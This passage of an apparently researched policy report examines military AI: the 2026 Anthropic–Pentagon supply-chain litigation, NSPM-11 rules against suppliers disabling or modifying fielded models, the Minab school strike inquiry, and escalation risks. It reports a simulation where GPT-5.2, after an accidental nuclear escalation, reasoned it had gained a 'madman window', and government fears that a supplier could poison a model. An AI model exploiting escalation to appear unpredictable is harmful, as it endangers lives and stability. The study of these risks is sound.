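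The formal designation followed on 3 March. Its factual basis was a four-page memorandum by Michael, the official who had been negotiating with the company, although Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

In practice, the break with Anthropic was slower than the announcements suggested. Kane and Chaudhry reported that US Central Command used Claude through the Maven system during the 2026 campaign against Iran. In April Anthropic briefed several agencies on a new model, Mythos, and according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began to deploy it.

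### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law on supply-chain risk | Section 3252 of Title 10, for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
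| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Main reason for the Pentagon's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice to the company | Unlawfully late | Sufficient, because it came promptly afterwards |
| Effect | Cancelled the first designation and barred its enforcement | Left the second exclusion in force |

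In California, the government first argued that Anthropic might shut off Claude in the middle of an operation. It later dropped that argument and said instead that the company might "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's statements to the press. Lin held that the law on adversaries was aimed at covert sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban on all commercial activity.

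The 2018 law is broader. It applies to "any person", not only an adversary, and one of the risks it names is that someone will "manipulate" a product in a way that denies users its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that no bad motive is necessary. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". The court also relied on occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The incident discussed in the California ruling is weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in war, because it involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

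Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it refers to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The courts agreed more about the statutes than about motive. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on free speech, which relied on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, yet the Pentagon had awarded it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term. This explains well why the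 Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but less well why Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor's unrelated business, which was part of the California case.

The exclusion remained in force in late 2026. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend it, citing "an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the panel had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The full court had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026),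 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but may not enforce a general boycott. The difference matters financially to Anthropic, which told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Some contractors may avoid the company anyway. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, by lawyers at the firm Blank Rome, advised them to assess whether to stop using its products entirely.

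### The terms of other suppliers

The lawsuits revealed Anthropic's terms in detail, but much less about its competitors' terms. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers "have never raised" Anthropic's concerns suggests that they had accepted broader terms, but he made it while negotiating and had a reason to exaggerate.

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just gained from his company's loss, so his judgment is not independent evidence. A safety layer can block requests that a use policy can only forbid, but whether it gives OpenAI a check on the Pentagon depends on who controls it. If OpenAI can run and update the layer, it keeps some power over use. If the Pentagon can adjust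 the layer or turn it off, the layer helps officers follow the Pentagon's own rules but gives OpenAI no independent check.

The Pentagon had until early July 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its contracts with Google and every other company that sells it AI services. A supplier can still write to its customers about responsible use, but under that clause it has no right to forbid a lawful operation. Some employees of OpenAI and Google object to this, and filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

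The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to companies that accept the clause, because every developer shapes its model's behaviour through training, and any model may refuse a request that its user considers legitimate. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, but the uncertainty is real, since a company can no longer assume that honest motives will protect it.

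### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, made the Pentagon's position in this dispute policy for all national security agencies. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the two provisions that matter most to suppliers.

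Agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it. In practice, a supplier needs the government's approval to change a system in service. A promise never to use a remote switch would not satisfy the rule, because the supplier would still be able to use it. Claude Gov, as the California court described it, already met this standard once installed. The rule therefore matters more for models that a supplier runs on its own servers, where it could change the software or cut off access. A safety filter that let a company block a mission would probably break the rule too.

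This rule protects commanders from losing a tool in the middle of an operation because of a business dispute or because a hostile state has broken into the supplier's network. However, a company that discovers its model misreads a common type of vehicle cannot send out a correction until officials approve it, so officials need a way to approve urgent corrections quickly. The rule also cannot remove the influence that troubled the judges in Washington, because whoever trains the next version will still decide much of how it behaves. The government can protect itself by testing a new version and keeping the old one if it prefers.

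NSPM-11 also directs agencies to terminate contracts, either for convenience or for default, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The government can generally end a contract for convenience without proving that the supplier did anything wrong, and it pays for work already done. Termination for default means that the supplier has failed to perform, and it can leave the supplier liable for the cost of a replacement and damage its chances of winning other contracts.

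The word "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal is not enough, but the quoted text does not specify how many would be, or whether public criticism counts as conduct. Agencies must act only as far as the law permits. Lin's judgment helps define that limit, because she held that the government may choose its suppliers but may not punish one for its opinions. A company that openly negotiates a restriction and gets an official to sign it has also not defaulted on anything, so termination for convenience would be the more defensible way to end its contract.

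### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the Pentagon is that commanders answer to elected leaders, while nobody elects the head of an AI company. The administration also makes this democratic argument for relying on the chain of command. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

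There are also practical reasons for this view. Anthropic's ban would still apply if the Army wanted to use Claude in a loitering munition that had passed its tests, its legal review and both rounds of senior approval under Directive 3000.09. A force that used models from five companies might have to follow five different sets of restrictions, each with its own definition of "autonomous". An officer should not have to work out during an operation which set applies.

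A company's refusal is less than a veto, however, when the military can buy elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal stopped the Pentagon from using one company's model in certain ways, and Hegseth pointed out that he had other suppliers. A refusal would come closer to a veto if the few companies with the best models all refused the same use, or if the military depended so heavily on one model that replacing it would take months.

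Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows the limits of its product. It trained and tested Claude and concluded that the model could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Manufacturers of aircraft and explosives also state the conditions in which their products are safe, and doing so does not put them in the chain of command. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that his proposals were based on knowledge of how the models fail, not on a judgment of how the Pentagon conducts operations.

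Punishing a supplier for such a warning could also make everyone less safe. If a company can lose its defence business by saying its model is unfit for a task, its competitors have a reason not to look for the same weakness or not to disclose it. The officials who approve autonomous weapons rely on test evidence, and some of the most useful evidence is likely to come from the model's developers.

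### Reliability and authority

The two restrictions rested on different arguments. The argument for restricting autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, so evidence could in principle settle it. Anthropic and the Pentagon could agree on a task, the conditions and a maximum rate of mistaken attacks, then test Claude. If Claude met the standard, Anthropic would have to lift the restriction for that task or admit that it had another objection. If Claude failed, the Pentagon's own rules should keep it out of the weapon, even if the contract allowed its use.

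The restriction on surveillance was mainly about authority. Anthropic's main concern was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a more accurate model would make that problem worse. Anthropic also had a concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The Pentagon's democratic argument is strongest on surveillance, because Anthropic was in effect asking for a stricter rule than Congress had passed. Critics of the surveillance can answer that the law is out of date, but a contract with one supplier is a poor substitute for changing it.

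Both the company and the Pentagon blurred this distinction. The company presented evidence of Claude's failures, but it also argued that giving up the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values", which made it easier for officials to treat a technical warning as politics. The Pentagon answered a claim about what the model could do with a claim about who was in charge, although authority to use a weapon does not affect its accuracy.

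At the hearing in May, the unreliability of AI became an argument for the government. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to every large language model, so they don't justify replacing Claude with a competitor's model. They are reasons to be careful about using any such model in a weapon, which was Anthropic's own position.

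### What allies and rivals can infer

The litigation is useful to allies because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put on record who tests Claude Gov, who can change it and what its maker can see, in more detail than governments usually release about military software. But the protection in NSPM-11 is for the US government, so an ally that buys the same model will need its own contract terms to prevent the supplier from disabling or changing it. The ally may also worry that Washington could one day tell the supplier to stop serving it, since a US administration has threatened to compel Anthropic to serve the Pentagon.

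"Any lawful use" also means different things in different countries. Most NATO members have joined Additional Protocol I and the United States has not, so a use that is lawful for American forces might be unlawful for an ally working with them. Anthropic's restrictions would not have solved this, because one protected only Americans and the other did not depend on any country's law.

A rival could not have relied on those restrictions, because it had no rights under the contract and even Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon was keeping to it. The dispute shows that the US government will not let a supplier set limits on its use of force, but it does not show that the Pentagon plans to let a language model choose whom to kill. A cautious rival might still assume so, because the Pentagon excluded a major supplier rather than accept a ban on that use. Neither court decided whether such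 a use would be safe or lawful. A foreign government would have to consult Directive 3000.09 to find out whether American policy allows it, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive without asking Congress.

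## Recording, investigating and answering for failures

An armed force that strikes the wrong building has to find out why before it can decide who is responsible or prevent similar mistakes. AI makes this harder because the mistake may have come from an old database entry, the software, a hurried reviewer or an order to strike faster. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. More than nine months later, the public still cannot tell which of these was the main cause.

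### Telling one kind of failure from another

If targeting software mistakes a clinic for a barracks and recommends a strike, an investigator would first run the same version of the model on the data it had at the time. If the model repeats the mistake, the investigator would correct the data and run it again. The data were at fault if the model then identifies the clinic correctly, and the model was at fault if it does not. If the software had marked the building as doubtful and an operator approved the strike anyway, the error was the operator's, unless a commander had left too little time for anyone to check.

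| Failure | What the records must contain | How the evidence gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Data error | The data as they stood that day, with the source and date of each entry | Staff correct the database and keep no old copy |
| Model error | The model version, its settings, its input and its output | The supplier replaces the model |
| Operator error | The recommendation and warnings on the screen, how long the operator looked at them and what the operator did | The log stores only the approval |
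| Command decision | Who set the pace, the thresholds and the number of reviewers, and who approved the strike | Commanders give the orders by word of mouth |

Rerunning works less well for language models, whose answers to the same input can vary, so the force has to save the original answer. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy of the logs, since the unit has an interest in what they contain. A good log can record that an officer approved a file after 40 seconds, but not whether the officer read it.

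### What is established about Minab

*Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Iranian officials counted 156 dead at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, including 120 children and 26 teachers. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher figure of 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

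The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States fired in that war. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Cooper of Central Command conceded on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The government has conceded nothing more. President Trump first blamed Iran and later said he was not certain who was responsible, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

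The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016. The school also had a website. Anyone who checked the location against public sources could therefore have found the school years before the war.

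The UN mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building itself, not hit it by accident while attacking the base. It found that the attack was indiscriminate and resulted from what Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, calls a "reckless failure of target verification". Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes the attack as intentionally targeting a school building, which could wrongly suggest that the mission found the Americans knew children were inside. If the mission is right, the missile hit its intended target, and the question is why the building was on a target list.

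The mission based its conclusions on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. It wrote to the US government three times and received no reply. Iran refused it free access and answered about a quarter of its requests for information. A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible.

US forces used the Maven system to help plan the opening strikes, but it is not established whether Maven proposed this target. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly.

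### What officials have told the press

Accounts of the causes come mostly from unnamed officials. The fullest is a Bloomberg investigation from September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it in a newsletter strongly critical of the administration. Bloomberg reported that American databases still listed the compound as a military site. An analyst noticed in 2019 that part of it had changed, but logged this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the *Los Angeles Times* also reported the missed note, although the two outlets may have relied on some of the same sources.

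Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. By contrast, three of CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts, and that people had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

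Both accounts could be true. The platform may have displayed a warning that the record was old, while no software compared the record with newer images and flagged the error. Adding the missing check would require better software, whereas preventing people from ignoring warnings would require more time or stricter rules. A log of what appeared on the screen, and who dismissed it, would largely establish what happened.

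In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. That is a fair defence of the reviewers, but the headline presents a false choice between blaming humans and blaming AI. If staff relied on software for a check it was not designed to make, that decision was part of the cause, even if the software had no faults.

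From what has been reported, Minab appears to have resulted from a data error that several later checks missed, and the fast pace seems to have made the error less likely to be caught. No public evidence shows that a model misread an image. This account is inferred from leaks, and the full findings could change it.

### What the companies said

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike, the company added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as a repair of the gap that investigators found. The addition suggests that the function was feasible, but it is not an admission of fault. American courts generally do not accept later repairs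 as proof of negligence, because companies would otherwise have a reason to leave defects unfixed.

Palantir's denial does not rule out a safety failure, because software can meet its specification and still be unsafe if its users believe it does more. An investigator would therefore want the training materials and the contract as well as the code, to find out who told Central Command's staff what Maven checked.

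Anthropic supplied the Claude model used in Maven. Its head, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so the people best able to diagnose an error in Claude cannot tell whether one occurred.

### The unpublished findings

The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Central Command received the findings in April. An official told CNN that the later delay arose because the failures went back years and required a further look. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members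 of Congress demanded the findings' release on 13 July.

Bloomberg reported in October that top officials meant to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections (cited in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Tracing a mistake with roots in 2019 may well take months, but that does not explain holding the report until after an election.

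The American military has published investigations more quickly before. In October 2015 one of its aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, and Central Command released a redacted investigation within seven months.

Israel has a standing body for such cases, the General Staff's fact-finding mechanism. Its members come from outside the involved unit's chain of command, and it passes its findings to the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. After Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza on 1 April 2024, the army published its main findings within four days. It said that officers had wrongly believed the cars held gunmen and had broken procedure. The army dismissed two of them and reprimanded three senior commanders.

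The Israeli case shows that a force at war can explain a mistake quickly, but not that Israel usually does so. Six of the seven dead were foreigners whose governments were demanding answers, and the army has published much less about most strikes that killed Palestinians. The mechanism is also part of the military it investigates.

### The American civilian harm programme

The Pentagon had built an organisation to prevent and examine mistakes like the one at Minab. In August 2022, a year after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It put specialists into the military's main commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and train staff. Congress wrote the centre into law that December.

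The specialists helped planners work out where civilians lived and gathered, challenged assumptions about targets, and assessed reports of harm after strikes. They advised commanders but could not veto an attack.

Starting in 2025, the Pentagon dismantled most of these units on Hegseth's orders. Erfan cites Bloomberg figures showing that their staff fell by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department, which implies up to 200 before. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon itself, in an unreleased review, named the reduced staffing as a contributing cause.

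A larger team would have been most useful before the first day. The compound was a fixed site that had been in the databases for years, so specialists checking such sites for schools and hospitals would have had weeks or months to find one with a website. On the first day, even a larger team might not have caught the error, because ten people working 12 hours each would have had only about seven minutes for each of 1,000 targets.

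The cuts also show that a statute can give a programme only limited protection. Congress required the centre to exist, but the Pentagon could still remove most of the people doing the programme's work.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards, because a force that does not assess its strikes cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. He added that militaries seldom ask suppliers for features that protect civilians, and so do not get them.

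### A repository for failures and near misses

According to Liang, the incident repository in the Senate's draft rules would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository and the records of target selection that the draft also requires would give investigators much of the evidence listed in the table above.

Reports of near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. If an analyst had noticed the playground in Minab the day before the strike and removed the target, a report could have prompted a search for other targets with outdated records. But the strike itself might not qualify for the repository. If Maven did what its makers intended with an old record, there was no system failure, and it is debatable whether there was "unintended behaviour". A definition based on the result, such as any strike on something other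 than the intended kind of target, would avoid this problem.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for civil aviation in which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses and their own mistakes. NASA removes the names, so the aviation regulator does not see who reported. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person filed a report within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

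Armed forces could copy the confidentiality and the separation from the people who punish. Openness would be harder to copy, since a published list of the decoys that fool a drone would help an enemy. A targeting team may also never learn that it almost struck a school, whereas pilots usually know when they have nearly collided with something.

### UNIDIR's tabletop exercise

Governments outside the United States have also been considering what they would want after a failure. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* describes an exercise that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran at each of five regional consultations in 2025. State delegations and invited outsiders played officials of a country in a worsening conflict who had two months to buy three systems: electronic jamming equipment, a swarm of surveillance drones and a decision-support system for commanders.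 For each system, participants chose three of ten safeguards to prioritise.

The table gives each safeguard's percentage of the votes for the decision-support system. Because everyone had three votes, no safeguard could get more than about 33%.

| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated legal reviews | 17 | 18 | 16 | 19 | 18 |
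| Repeated performance reviews | 11 | 13 | 16 | 15 | 9 |
| Independent outside review | 2 | 1 | 16 | 11 | 4 |
| Buyer takes over maintenance | 15 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Access to training and test information | 17 | 15 | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Digital forensics | 7 | 11 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| Supplier guarantees reliability | 21 | 19 | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| Supplier discloses new weaknesses | 6 | 20 | 3 | 15 | 13 |

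For the decision-support system, legal review was the only safeguard with steady support in every region. For the jammers and drones, participants cared more about reliability and upkeep. They seem to have recognised that software that advises on the use of force raises legal questions even when it is not a weapon. The least popular safeguard was a "backdoor" through which the supplier could watch for weaknesses, which got no more than 2 per cent in any region for the decision-support system. The American government is evidently not unusual in refusing to let suppliers keep access to its systems.

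The regional differences deserve less weight because so few people voted. The percentages are consistent with about 31 votes from Europe and North America and 27 from Latin America, cast by roughly ten and nine people respectively. The apparent European enthusiasm for forensics rests on six votes. Afina cautions that the results do not represent regional positions.

The European and North American group skipped the second half for lack of time. The other participants reviewed an incident in which an AI system worked as instructed but had unintended consequences, and then one in which it malfunctioned. They wanted a force to suspend the system at once, send in a forensic team and check the contract for the supplier's liability. They also wanted a commander's screen to show the expected civilian harm, along with an explanation of what a figure such as a "success rate" measures.

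In the discussions, some of these wishes conflicted. Many participants wanted full control of maintenance, but most of them admitted their countries lacked the people to do it. Others valued outside reviewers but feared leaks, so they suggested vetting the reviewers or giving the job to a parliamentary body. Buyers in poorer countries were especially worried that, without clear contract terms, they would have no legal way to pursue a foreign supplier after an accident.

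### Who answers in law

A state breaches the rule on precautions and owes reparation if its forces fail to do everything feasible to verify a target, even if no individual is guilty. In Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), the group's Washington director, Sarah Yager, argued that the reported findings on Minab "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The school's website and the satellite images support that view. But Iran has few ways to make the United States pay reparation.

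Individual guilt is harder to establish. An officer who orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible for that order. Defenders of military AI sometimes suggest that this rule and command responsibility together leave no gap in accountability, because a human commander is always in charge.

According to reports on Minab, an analyst logged a change in the wrong system, and the staff who kept the main database never saw it. Reviewers reportedly trusted the record, perhaps after dismissing a warning, and a commander approved what looked like a lawful target. Senior officials had earlier cut the team that might have questioned it. Several of these people may have been careless without any of them committing a war crime, because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. If no subordinate committed a crime, command responsibility does not apply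 to their superiors.

The UN mission found recklessness, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, a reviewer who ignored repeated alerts would be at greater legal risk than one who never saw any. But Rona, who writes on the laws of war, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

So criminal law has a gap. The best reply is that the gap is old and partly deliberate, because soldiers have always made honest mistakes and the law does not treat every mistake as a crime. Armed forces can still discipline people for negligence. After Kunduz, the United States disciplined 16 people, including a general, but prosecuted none, because investigators found that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. Such discipline does hold people accountable, but it depends on the same chain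 of command whose decisions are in question.

AI widens the gap by dividing knowledge among more people, some of them outside the armed forces. Suppliers are difficult to sue because American courts often protect contractors that built equipment to government specifications or supported combat operations. Contract terms like those UNIDIR's participants wanted would help a government recover money from a supplier but would not give a victim's family a claim.

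Good records could narrow the gap. A commander who receives reports that a system relies on outdated data, and keeps using it without a fix, can't plead ignorance when it leads to an unlawful strike. That gives commanders a reason to discourage such reports, so a repository would have to protect the people who file them from those commanders.

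## How military AI can escalate a crisis

The inquiry into the Minab school strike has taken months, but in a crisis between nuclear powers, a government that has just been attacked may have less than an hour to decide whether the attack was deliberate.

Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in command intended. Engineers can reduce this risk by making a drone less likely to mistake a fishing boat for a warship. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act, and engineers can do less to prevent it because they cannot tell the drone's owner which attacks the enemy would treat as the start of a war.

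### Routes from a machine to a wider war

One danger is that AI systems can escalate a fight faster than commanders can intervene. Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with armed drone boats set to return fire. One boat fires a warning shot at a smuggler. A boat from the other navy classifies the shot as an attack and fires back, and two minutes later a dozen boats are fighting. Every boat has followed its instructions, and neither admiral has made a decision since the first shot. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* surveys warnings of such "flash wars", but there is no known case of one.

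The closest thing to evidence is a war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, which suggests one way escalation could happen. A government that sets its boats to fire automatically as a warning also gives up the chance to decide what happens next. RAND calls the work exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often autonomous systems would lead to a fight, or whether the same players would have started one with slower weapons.

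A malfunction can also look deliberate. Suppose jamming disrupts a surveillance drone's navigation, and the drone flies 20 kilometres into a neighbour's airspace towards an air base. The state that owns it discovers the failure within minutes and phones the neighbour to explain. But a state that was testing the neighbour's defences would give the same explanation, so the neighbour learns little from the call.

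*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) included this problem in a simulation where language models led two invented nuclear powers. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the rules would replace it with a more severe one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. A side that takes ten such actions therefore has a 40 to 80 per cent chance of at least one accident, and accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. The models did not always try to undo the damage. After one accident, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reasoned that it had gained a "'madman' window", because its rival might now believe it would escalate unpredictably. A human government might see the same opportunity, which gives its rival another reason to doubt an apology.

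Military actions are harder to interpret as signals when no person chose them. A government may pull its destroyers back from a disputed coast to show that it wants to talk. If software then sends the government's patrol drones to fill the gap in coverage, the rival sees ships leaving and drones arriving, and may conclude that the withdrawal was a trick. Any escalation would be accidental even though the drones worked as designed, because no commander intended them to approach the coast. RAND's team expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the human signals involved in deterrence, especially those meant to de-escalate.

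Warning systems gave false alarms before AI. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. He was right, and the warning had been triggered by sunlight reflected off clouds.

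Suppose that AI software combines satellite, radar and radio data to estimate the probability of an attack. It could prevent a false alarm by detecting that the radar shows nothing. But if it compares the sources badly, the officer might see only a 90 per cent probability of attack, without the odd detail that made Petrov suspicious, and automation bias would make that figure hard to reject. Real attacks are so rare that no officer could learn from experience how often such a warning is right. A commander who retaliates against an imaginary attack does not fit either definition of escalation neatly, because the commander intends to fire and knows that this means war, but wrongly believes that the war has already begun.

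Fear of losing nuclear forces is an unusual cause of escalation because AI that works well makes the fear worse. Suppose a country hides 40 nuclear missiles on lorries in its forests, and its rival trains software to find lorries in satellite images. If the rival can locate 90 per cent of them, about four would survive a surprise attack. At 98 per cent, probably one or none would. The country cannot find out the true figure, so in a crisis it may assume the worst and scatter its launchers, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. These steps are defensive, but the rival could mistake them for preparations to attack. Such inadvertent escalation could happen even if the rival had never planned to use its software for a first strike.

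Nuclear powers do plan around such fears. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in deterrence. One response is to give weapons more autonomy. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) described Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross the ocean by itself and attack the American coast, presumably after an American first strike had destroyed the Kremlin.

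Governments may also take risks with machines that they would not take with people. An air force that would never send a crewed aircraft past a rival's missile base may send a drone there every week. If the rival shoots it down, the air force may send another with an armed escort, and each step seems minor because nobody has died. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) describes an emerging consensus among researchers that drones make leaders more willing to start conflicts. He argues that drones also help to keep a crisis from growing, which he calls "remote-controlled restraint".

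### When the loss is only a machine

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. Tension was already high because President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran. Trump said afterwards that he had called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due, because an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not lead to a wider war because the aircraft had no crew. Trump's explanation supports this, but it also shows that the loss of an aircraft without a crew nearly led to deadly strikes.

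In March 2023, according to the United States, a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone came down. The United States protested and resumed drone flights, but did not retaliate with force.

Neither case shows what would have happened if a crew had died. Lin-Greenberg tested this with nearly identical war games, whose design he explained in War on the Rocks. In each game, a rival shot down one of the team's aircraft, which was a drone in some games and had a crew in others. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that all three teams that lost aircrew approved strikes, and that two of them also sent troops to recover the wreckage and the crew's remains. The four teams that lost a drone all thought some response was necessary, but none launched strikes. If the crew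 made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance only about one time in 35.

Seven teams is a small sample, and the aircraft in the games was remotely piloted, so a person had decided where it flew. The result may not hold for a drone that strays by itself, or for the tenth drone lost in a month. The result also concerns only the side that loses the drone. If a drone kills somebody, the victim's government has lost a person, however little the attacker risked. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead governments to use force more often, even as they help to limit each crisis. The games did not measure which effect is larger, so they do not show whether drones make war less likely overall.

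Drones could also slow a crisis down if a force puts them between its people and the enemy. An attack on an unmanned picket boat 50 kilometres ahead of the fleet would warn the admiral without killing any sailors. The government could then spend a day finding out what had happened before responding. But a rival may also attack the boat more readily because no sailors would die. RAND concluded from its war game that crewed systems may deter better than unmanned ones, but that replacing crewed systems with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker commitment.

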